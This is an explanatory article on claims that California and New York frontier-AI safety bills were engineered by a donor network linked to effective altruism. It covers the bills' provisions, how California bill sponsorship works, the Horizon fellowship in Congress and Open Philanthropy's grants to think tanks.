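# Claims that AI safety bills were manufactured by a small effective-altruist network, 2023–2025

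## The bills, the groups behind them and what counts as astroturfing

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. The bills define these models mainly by the computing power or money used to train them. The stated aim of the bills was to reduce the risk of catastrophe, for instance from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Much of the opposition concerned cost, vague wording and the danger of driving companies out of the state. But some opponents argued that neither the public nor most experts wanted these laws. They said a small network of organisations had written the bills and manufactured the appearance of support, with money from effective altruists. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose priorities include catastrophic risks from AI.

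This charge came from investors and from accelerationist writers, who believe AI should develop as fast as possible with little or no regulation. The White House took it up in 2025. Some of these critics spoke of a "doomer cult". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

### The three bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and versions of those models that a developer spent more than $10 million training further. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that included tests for "critical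 harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill's thresholds excluded startups, small businesses and academics, contrary to opponents' claims. It also describes a late amendment, requested by the AI company Anthropic, that let the state's attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened.

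The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May 2024. After ten rounds of amendment, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy's *SB 1047* page. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting chiefly that it covered models based on their size and cost and ignored how risky their actual uses were (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

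Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener used his second bill, SB 53, to turn them into legislation. The official analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers must produce a simpler report. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within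 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not require developers to meet any particular standard of safety. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel", as it left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Late in the process, the legislature also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

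The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0 on 28 May 2025, before the experts had reported, so that vote is poor evidence of agreement on the final text. Plural Policy's *SB 53* page also lists the later votes, which were 59–7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29–8 in the Senate on 13 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented it as a response to the experts' report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

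New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed both houses on 12 June 2025. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) recounts that it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December, and by then California had its own law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul proposed to replace the whole bill with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in. She signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it in January 2026. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main changes: a threshold of $500 million in revenue in place of thresholds based on computing costs, lower penalties, and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The duties now closely follow California's, requiring a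 framework from large developers and transparency reports from all frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes one difference, which is that New York developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

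The two bills that became law are therefore mostly about disclosure. Opponents who first made their charge against a bill with audit and shutdown requirements repeated it in 2025 against SB 53, which had neither by the time it passed.

### Who writes a bill in California

In Congress, the "sponsor" of a bill is the legislator whose name is on it. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that California calls that legislator the "author", and that the sponsor is the person or group who brought the idea or the text to the author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* describes a sponsor as someone who "develops a measure and advocates its passage". The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported in *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* that sponsors often write the talking points, lead the testimony at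 hearings and round up votes. Assemblyman Ken Cooley readily told KQED that he was "certainly not an energy expert" and that someone else had written the bill he was carrying to change the state's climate law.

Outside groups sponsor a large share of the bills that become law in California. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger, 2022) used official bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40% of the bills that legislators introduced and on more than 60% of those that became law. A newspaper count for 2007–08, summarised in California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*, found sponsors on 39% of all bills. For 2013–14, KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* identified 712 sponsored bills by searching the analyses for "sponsored by". All but four legislators had carried at least one. Of the sponsored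 bills, 67% became law, compared with 43% of bills overall. Groups may choose bills that were likely to pass anyway, though Kroeger still found a link between sponsorship and passage among otherwise similar bills.

Legislators do not have to name a bill's sponsor, but the custom of doing so is fairly strong. The official analysis of one bill from 2001–02 names even the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as its sponsor. Still, everyone KQED interviewed thought the public record missed some sponsors. Critics of sponsorship complain that legislators do not fully understand the bills they carry and that sponsors make the decisions. Jessica Levinson, a law professor who specialises in governance ethics, told KQED that disclosure was the key.

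The sponsors of both AI bills were public. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as the three sponsors of SB 1047. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Most laws that California enacted over two decades also had outside sponsors, so sponsorship alone does not prove a plot. If these bills were different, the difference has to lie in who the sponsors were, who paid them and how they presented their support.

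### The sponsors and their donors

Effective altruism (EA) took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and people in the United States who compared charities by results. Its followers try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and then to fund or do those things. Much of the money goes to causes such as malaria prevention. But part of the movement came to think that preventing a global catastrophe, from an engineered pandemic or from advanced AI, would do even more good because so many future lives depend on it. The name became a political liability in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

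The largest grant-maker with ties to the movement is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as work on AI risk. It had given several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety before SB 1047 existed.

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying arm is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth organisation later renamed Encode, in 2020 while she was in high school. It initially opposed the use of algorithms in bail decisions. The Secure AI Project is a small policy group that develops and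 promotes legislation to reduce severe risks from AI.

Economic Security California Action fits the critics' account least well. It belongs to a family of organisations that campaign for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power, a cause with its own history and donors. When SB 1047 passed, the organisation's director, Teri Olle, said in Wiener's press release that it was time to "hold Big Tech accountable". She used the language of anti-monopoly politics and did not mention extinction.

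Some of these names come in pairs because of US tax law. A charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation, can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only as a limited part of its work and must stay out of election campaigns. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may lobby for legislation without limit and do some election work, but gifts to it are not deductible as charity. Organisations that want to do both research and lobbying therefore often set up one of each, as the American Civil Liberties Union did long ago. Think tanks and their "action funds" routinely share a name and have overlapping leaders.

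The same rules determine how much outsiders can learn about a group's funding. Neither kind of group generally has to publish a list of its donors. But charities and foundations must name in their annual tax returns the organisations that receive their larger grants, and Open Philanthropy has kept a public database of its grants. Money is therefore usually easier to trace through the giver's records than the recipient's, and harder to trace when it comes from an individual or passes through an advocacy nonprofit.

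### What astroturfing is

Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas gave AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, its political meaning in 1985, when he dismissed a pile of letters from supposedly ordinary constituents as mail generated by the insurance industry. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch, Stier and colleagues, 2020), a study of a covert campaign by South Korea's intelligence service, defines political astroturfing as centrally coordinated disinformation in which participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Applied to legislation, astroturfing means hiding the origin of an organised, paid-for campaign and passing it off as spontaneous support from ordinary people.

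Neither money nor organisation alone meets that definition. A foundation that gives to a think tank and publishes the grant is openly paying for advocacy, even if the think tank would close without it. Lobbyists are paid to persuade, and the officials they meet know it; California requires registration once a person exceeds 25 contacts with decision makers in two months. Grassroots groups often have rich donors too. If a billionaire pays the organisers and the people who then call their senator mean what they say, the calls are real. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the consulting firms that recruit citizens for corporate campaigns. He found that they often look for people who already agree with the client, so even a commercial campaign can recruit sincere supporters.

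A borderline case is a group with a handful of staff, one large donor and few members that calls itself a movement or claims to speak for the public. This exaggeration can mislead a legislator, but whether it is astroturfing depends on what the group hides. A bill with little public support can also have honest sponsors.

### Funded, coordinated or manufactured

Critics of the AI bills have tended to run together three claims of rising strength, and each needs its own evidence.

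The weakest claim is that donors linked to effective altruism funded the groups that backed the bills. Grant databases and tax returns can settle most of this, but they cannot show what the money bought, since a grant for technical research in 2022 is not a payment for lobbying in 2024. The timing and stated purpose of a grant matter, as does the donor's share of the group's budget.

A second claim is that the groups were coordinated. Evidence of this would be shared drafts, staff who moved between the organisations, common talking points, or a funder who assigned the roles. Some of the coordination was public. On the day of the veto, the three groups behind SB 1047, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), with a press contact for each.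 Coalitions for and against most bills do this. The claim is damaging only if groups that presented themselves as independent secretly took direction from a single source.

Anyone who calls the support manufactured is also claiming that it would not have existed without the donors and that someone misrepresented it. The first claim is hard to prove because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. It looks less likely if people who took no money from the network backed the bills for their own reasons, or if pollsters with no stake in the outcome found similar views. Misrepresentation leaves evidence, such as front groups with concealed backers, invented supporters, or scripted letters under the names of people who never agreed to send them.

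Investigators have found such traces in other campaigns. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that broadband companies had secretly paid for a campaign that submitted some 8.5 million comments to a 2017 federal consultation on internet rules. The contractors had fabricated nearly all of the comments, using real people's names without their consent. To establish this, investigators had to show that the people named had not sent the comments. Grant records alone could not have shown that, however large the grants.

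## 2023: Grants, fellowships and the word "cult" in Washington

The charge began in Washington, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In June the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that called the worry about AI risk a cult. In October a Politico reporter, Brendan Bordelon, traced the money behind some of the people advising Congress. Andreessen wanted almost no regulation of AI, while the researchers Bordelon quoted wanted Congress to deal with harms that AI was already causing.

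### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June, Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI could improve almost everything people care about and that the public debate had turned into a moral panic. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). To explain who was behind the panic, he borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle.

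In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle examined why industries so often support costly rules, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. The theory does not require the two groups to conspire, or the Baptists to be wrong about alcohol. Yandle thought such alliances did best when they addressed a widely shared public concern.

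Andreessen moved the example to national Prohibition. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened human existence, and his bootleggers were AI executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He argued that the bootleggers usually win. He pointed to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks grew much larger after it passed. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison in July on a podcast his firm sponsors.

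The argument so far is about regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion was reasonable just after Altman had asked for licences. Yandle made much the same argument in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), which cast Altman as both a "Baptist", who supports regulation on moral grounds, and a potential "bootlegger", who profits from it. It also noted that Microsoft's president had backed licensing. Yandle left open whether Altman's motives were altruistic and did not call anyone a cultist.

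But Andreessen also claimed that some of the Baptists were bootleggers themselves, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets paid them to attack AI. He wrote that safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". This stretches the theory a good deal, since Yandle's bootlegger makes money from the law, while a researcher on a foundation grant is paid whether or not Congress acts. A career in AI safety does depend on people continuing to worry about AI, and that is a reason to check what such researchers claim. Andreessen had a stake as well. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME.

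His evidence for the payments was a string of links. The two that concerned money led to a page of tax filings for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about AI, and a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Another led to a Stanford report. The critic Alan Jacobs objected, in an annotated copy of the essay, that Stanford's researchers had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern, and wrote that calling this "paid to attack AI" looked like a plain lie.

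Andreessen then wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult, and mentioned the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family as earlier Californian examples. He said the cult had attracted some real industry experts and wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried. His main evidence was a resemblance to millenarianism, the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming and that a devoted group will bring it about or survive it. He copied Wikipedia's definition of the term and inserted phrases about AI in square brackets. He also linked to a newsletter essay, a Twitter thread and a personal account of life at and around two Bay Area organisations, one of them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

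A personal account can be good evidence about a small community, but it has little bearing on the scientists and executives who signed the statement in May, many of whom had nothing to do with that community. The definition also fits too many people, including Andreessen himself, who expected AI to transform society and called it possibly the most important thing civilisation had ever created. The political scientist Henry Farrell applied the religious comparison to both camps in an article for The Economist. His *The Singularity is Nigh!* begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint.

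The word "cult" lets critics dismiss sincere believers, which the funding charge alone cannot do. If critics say that donors paid for an opinion, the people who hold it can answer that they held it before the money came. Andreessen had already granted that many of them were sincere. But if they belong to a cult, they are repeating what the group believes, so their sincerity no longer counts in their favour and a hundred of them agreeing is worth little more than one. Critics can also apply the word to experts whom nobody paid and to the donors themselves.

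Andreessen's account leaves almost no way for someone to worry about AI and count as an independent judge, since it treats anyone paid to worry as a bootlegger and everyone else as a cultist. He complained that believers in AI risk could not say what would prove them wrong. His account of them has the same problem unless it is tested against their behavior. If they do not think for themselves, they should at least agree with one another about policy.

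### The Horizon fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 13 October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people to work temporarily in Congress or the executive branch.

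If the aim was influence, the fellows were well placed. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the majority leader's chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows had posts with the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Bordelon took these facts from documents, interviews and Horizon's website. Neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy disputed them in their published replies.

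The fellows' work in those jobs is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September. Bordelon concluded that fellows appeared to have direct roles in writing AI bills, but nobody produced a clause that a fellow had written. The offices gave mixed answers. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the fellow always worked under senior staff and that the senator decided policy. Young's fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy, and the Commerce Committee's had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Rounds's office did not respond.

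Two specialists in government ethics objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. He described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. This is the closest the article comes to a charge of astroturfing, but Skaggs inferred it from how the funding was structured, and Horizon published the fellows' names and biographies. A senator who hired a fellow could easily find out about Horizon, but would have to look further to learn who had funded it.

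Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation, and that even then Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon had found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, according to which the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document does not quite contradict Zwetsloot, because applicants can be interested in such risks without believing in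 long-term AI risk. But a programme that advertises for people with that interest will attract many believers without screening anyone.

Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon may well have run its own affairs by then, but it still relied heavily on the same couple's money.

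The same article counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which does not look like a partisan operation. Some fellows had published essays that criticised the apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposed heavy regulation. But the Washington Examiner found that many fellows went on to permanent government jobs, so the programme's influence can outlast the grant. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it, and two years after Bordelon's article, reporters still had not shown what the fellows had changed.

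Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organisations pay for technology fellows in Congress, among them TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that Horizon was doing something unusual, but a weaker one to Stretton, who objected to the practice itself. In December Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the association.

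Supporters and critics agreed that one cause of this was that Congress has very few staff who understand the technology. Zwetsloot told Politico that ideally government offices would employ their own experts, partly to stop corporate lobbyists from overpowering them, and programmes like Horizon would be unnecessary.

### Think tanks and an unpublished proposal

The fellowship was a small part of the spending. Bordelon also listed grants to research organisations and to one AI company:

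| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Horizon's first fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, for work on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
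| RAND, for work on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, had also received several grants, including one in 2020 specifically for Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Other critics, notably Nirit Weiss-Blatt, later drew much larger maps of such funding. The White House's allies took up her work in 2025.

Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy. A CSET spokesperson called Open Philanthropy the centre's largest donor, but said that the centre had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on present harms. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, said that strict rules kept funders from influencing its analysis and that the grants did not affect its AI recommendations.

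These answers address whether a donor gave orders, but not whether it picked recipients who were already likely to agree. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both 2023 grants at his own discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then a White House official, and Bordelon described him as a "luminary" among effective altruists. Open Philanthropy did not need to tell him that AI might be dangerous, and its money probably did not change his mind. But the grants still gave the donor a kind of influence, because they let RAND hire more people to work on the problems Matheny cared about.

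The investigation included an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to several people at the Omidyar Network, the policy organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Alstott attached a detailed plan for a licensing law that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that the plan was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep it and its attribution off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was not final.

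Policy experts routinely circulate drafts, and the recipients knew who had written this one, so nobody was posing as an ordinary citizen. Still, RAND's explanation is not very satisfying, because a draft sent to 40 congressional staff already functions as a finished proposal, and the public had no chance to argue with it. Bordelon noted that Alstott wrote during the month in which Open Philanthropy made its first 2023 grant to RAND. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, and RAND denied it.

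Alstott and Matheny also made their case publicly. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. The witness list for that committee's June hearing on AI (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*) gives some idea of how far the network dominated such hearings. Two of the five witnesses led think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, RAND and CSET. The other three were a venture capitalist, the head of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, and Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI fellow at Harvard.

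### Who would gain

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made most of the argument about how the network was affecting policy. Neither spoke for the industry, and Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Andreessen's definition of people "paid to be doomers" could also cover academics who study AI's harms.

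Raji feared that attention to extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the catastrophic risks "speculative science fiction" and said that Congress tends to get one attempt at a technology before it loses interest. Both were predicting how Congress would behave, and grant records cannot confirm those predictions. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk at once, which is true of analysts but does not address Venkatasubramanian's concern about legislators.

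Raji also argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies, because only a few firms could afford to comply. That made the donors' extensive ties to those companies relevant. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, Matheny had joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

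Levine rejected the idea that money motivated the funders or their grantees. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". If these statements are accurate, they answer the claim that the donors wanted to get richer, but they do not rule out other conflicts of interest. People can also favour a company because they believe in it or because their friends or relatives run it, and the replies did not address that. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the ties.

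Levine argued that licensing rules for frontier models would put costs on companies with vast resources and spare smaller ones, which were building less dangerous systems. Politico reported that many experts disagreed. The two sides were partly talking about different firms. As Levine said, a start-up that never trains a frontier model would escape the costs, but Raji's point was that one trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay them on top of its other expenses. The effect on start-ups depends largely on where the law sets its threshold and how hard a licence is to get. SB 1047 later included a high threshold but no licence.

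The licensing debate gives some evidence that people in the network, despite their common funders, friends and worry, were less united than Raji believed. Raji called them "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than the civil rights groups, which had only just begun to organise their own briefings in Congress. Matheny, Alstott and Scharre favoured licensing, the main proposal of the year, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it in June because it looked like "picking winners". Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees on AI policy did not share its concern about catastrophe.

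The claims became stronger as others repeated them. Four days after the story appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" across the capital. Bordelon had called Horizon "little-known", and Venkatasubramanian had said that it was "all kind of hidden", but much of the evidence came from public web pages. Lazzaro usefully added, for comparison, that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

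### RAND, the executive order and the letter to NIST

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in it. The Washington Examiner later reported that Matheny had told RAND staff at an internal meeting in October that their analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major executive action due the following week. His statement is better evidence of influence than anything about the fellows because he headed RAND. But governments usually want RAND to inform policy, and "informed" could mean anything from being cited in a footnote to writing a draft.

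The order gave several new tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would be able to fund outside research. On 14 December the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about those plans. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic signatories, who were the chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees.

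The House lawmakers criticized AI safety research on scientific grounds. In passages quoted in Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), they wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They did not want NIST to fund evaluation methods that lacked validity or research hidden behind corporate secrecy, and they asked for a briefing on how NIST would award grants.

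The letter did not name RAND. Politico nevertheless presented it on 26 December as a warning about a planned grant to a "tech-linked think tank", and the next day DailyAI named RAND in its headline, *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023). The committee may have had RAND in mind, but its complaint would apply equally to research by a company or a university. The word "self-referential" was the closest the letter came to Andreessen's picture of a closed group, and the lawmakers asked for the ordinary remedies of scientific merit and transparency. Two months later, Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited the lawmakers in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to argue that AI safety methods were contested and that NIST should build a sounder consensus.

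The letter also counts against the idea that the network had taken over Washington. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff, and Matheny had testified before it in June. The committee's leaders still sent NIST the letter, which was one of the sharpest official criticisms of AI safety research that year.

Early in 2024 the reporting turned to registered lobbying. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) found that the Center for AI Safety and the separate Center for AI Policy had registered their first federal lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. Critics told Politico that the campaign was a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. Registration put the groups' names and spending on a public record, which the fellowships and think-tank grants had not done in the same way.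 The sums were small next to those of the five technology companies in Lazzaro's comparison, which had averaged about $17 million a quarter in 2022, more than 80 times what the two groups spent together.

Later in 2024, Politico reported that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, was gaining the upper hand in Washington. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models, was by then co-chair of the House's AI task force. He told Politico that being scared was not enough, and that he needed to know what the threat was before he could legislate.

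## Who wrote SB 1047 and who stood to gain

Congress passed none of the licensing plans of 2023, and in 2024 the argument moved to California. SB 1047, a detailed bill aimed at the largest AI developers, gave critics a better target than a fellowship or a think-tank grant because its sponsors had openly helped write it. In July 2024 it also emerged that Dan Hendrycks, who led one of the sponsors, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools.

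### From the salons to a bill

Wiener seems to have picked up the subject socially. The New York Times reported that in 2023 he attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the report in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, an essay he published on his site Astral Codex Ten after the veto. Nathan Calvin worked on the bill as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In August 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, that people at San Francisco get-togethers talked about AI risk a lot, and that Wiener became "really taken with" it.

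Alexander also told a story that helps his side less. Someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart and was thinking about how he could help. Alexander told the story humorously, and the rest of his account came from anonymous supporters of the bill. But it suggests that people worried about AI were briefing Wiener early on, and that at least one of those conversations was arranged.

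Wiener put forward SB 294 in September 2023, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It was a bill of intent, which sets out what a legislator wants to achieve and leaves the rules for later. In May 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast discussion of SB 1047, Calvin said the Center for AI Safety had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries and a charity could do little direct policy work. He said Wiener approached the fund and the other two sponsors after the bill of intent came out, seeking help to turn it into full legislation.

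The technology site Pirate Wires, which was hostile to the bill, added a step to its account of these events after hearing from Calvin. In the corrected order, Wiener contacted the Center for AI Safety, the centre set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor his bill. The editor's note is confusing because it also quotes Calvin as saying that the fund came after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The corrected order fits better with the tax return summarised in Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, which dates the fund to July 2023, two months before SB 294. Calvin said the request for sponsors came after that bill.

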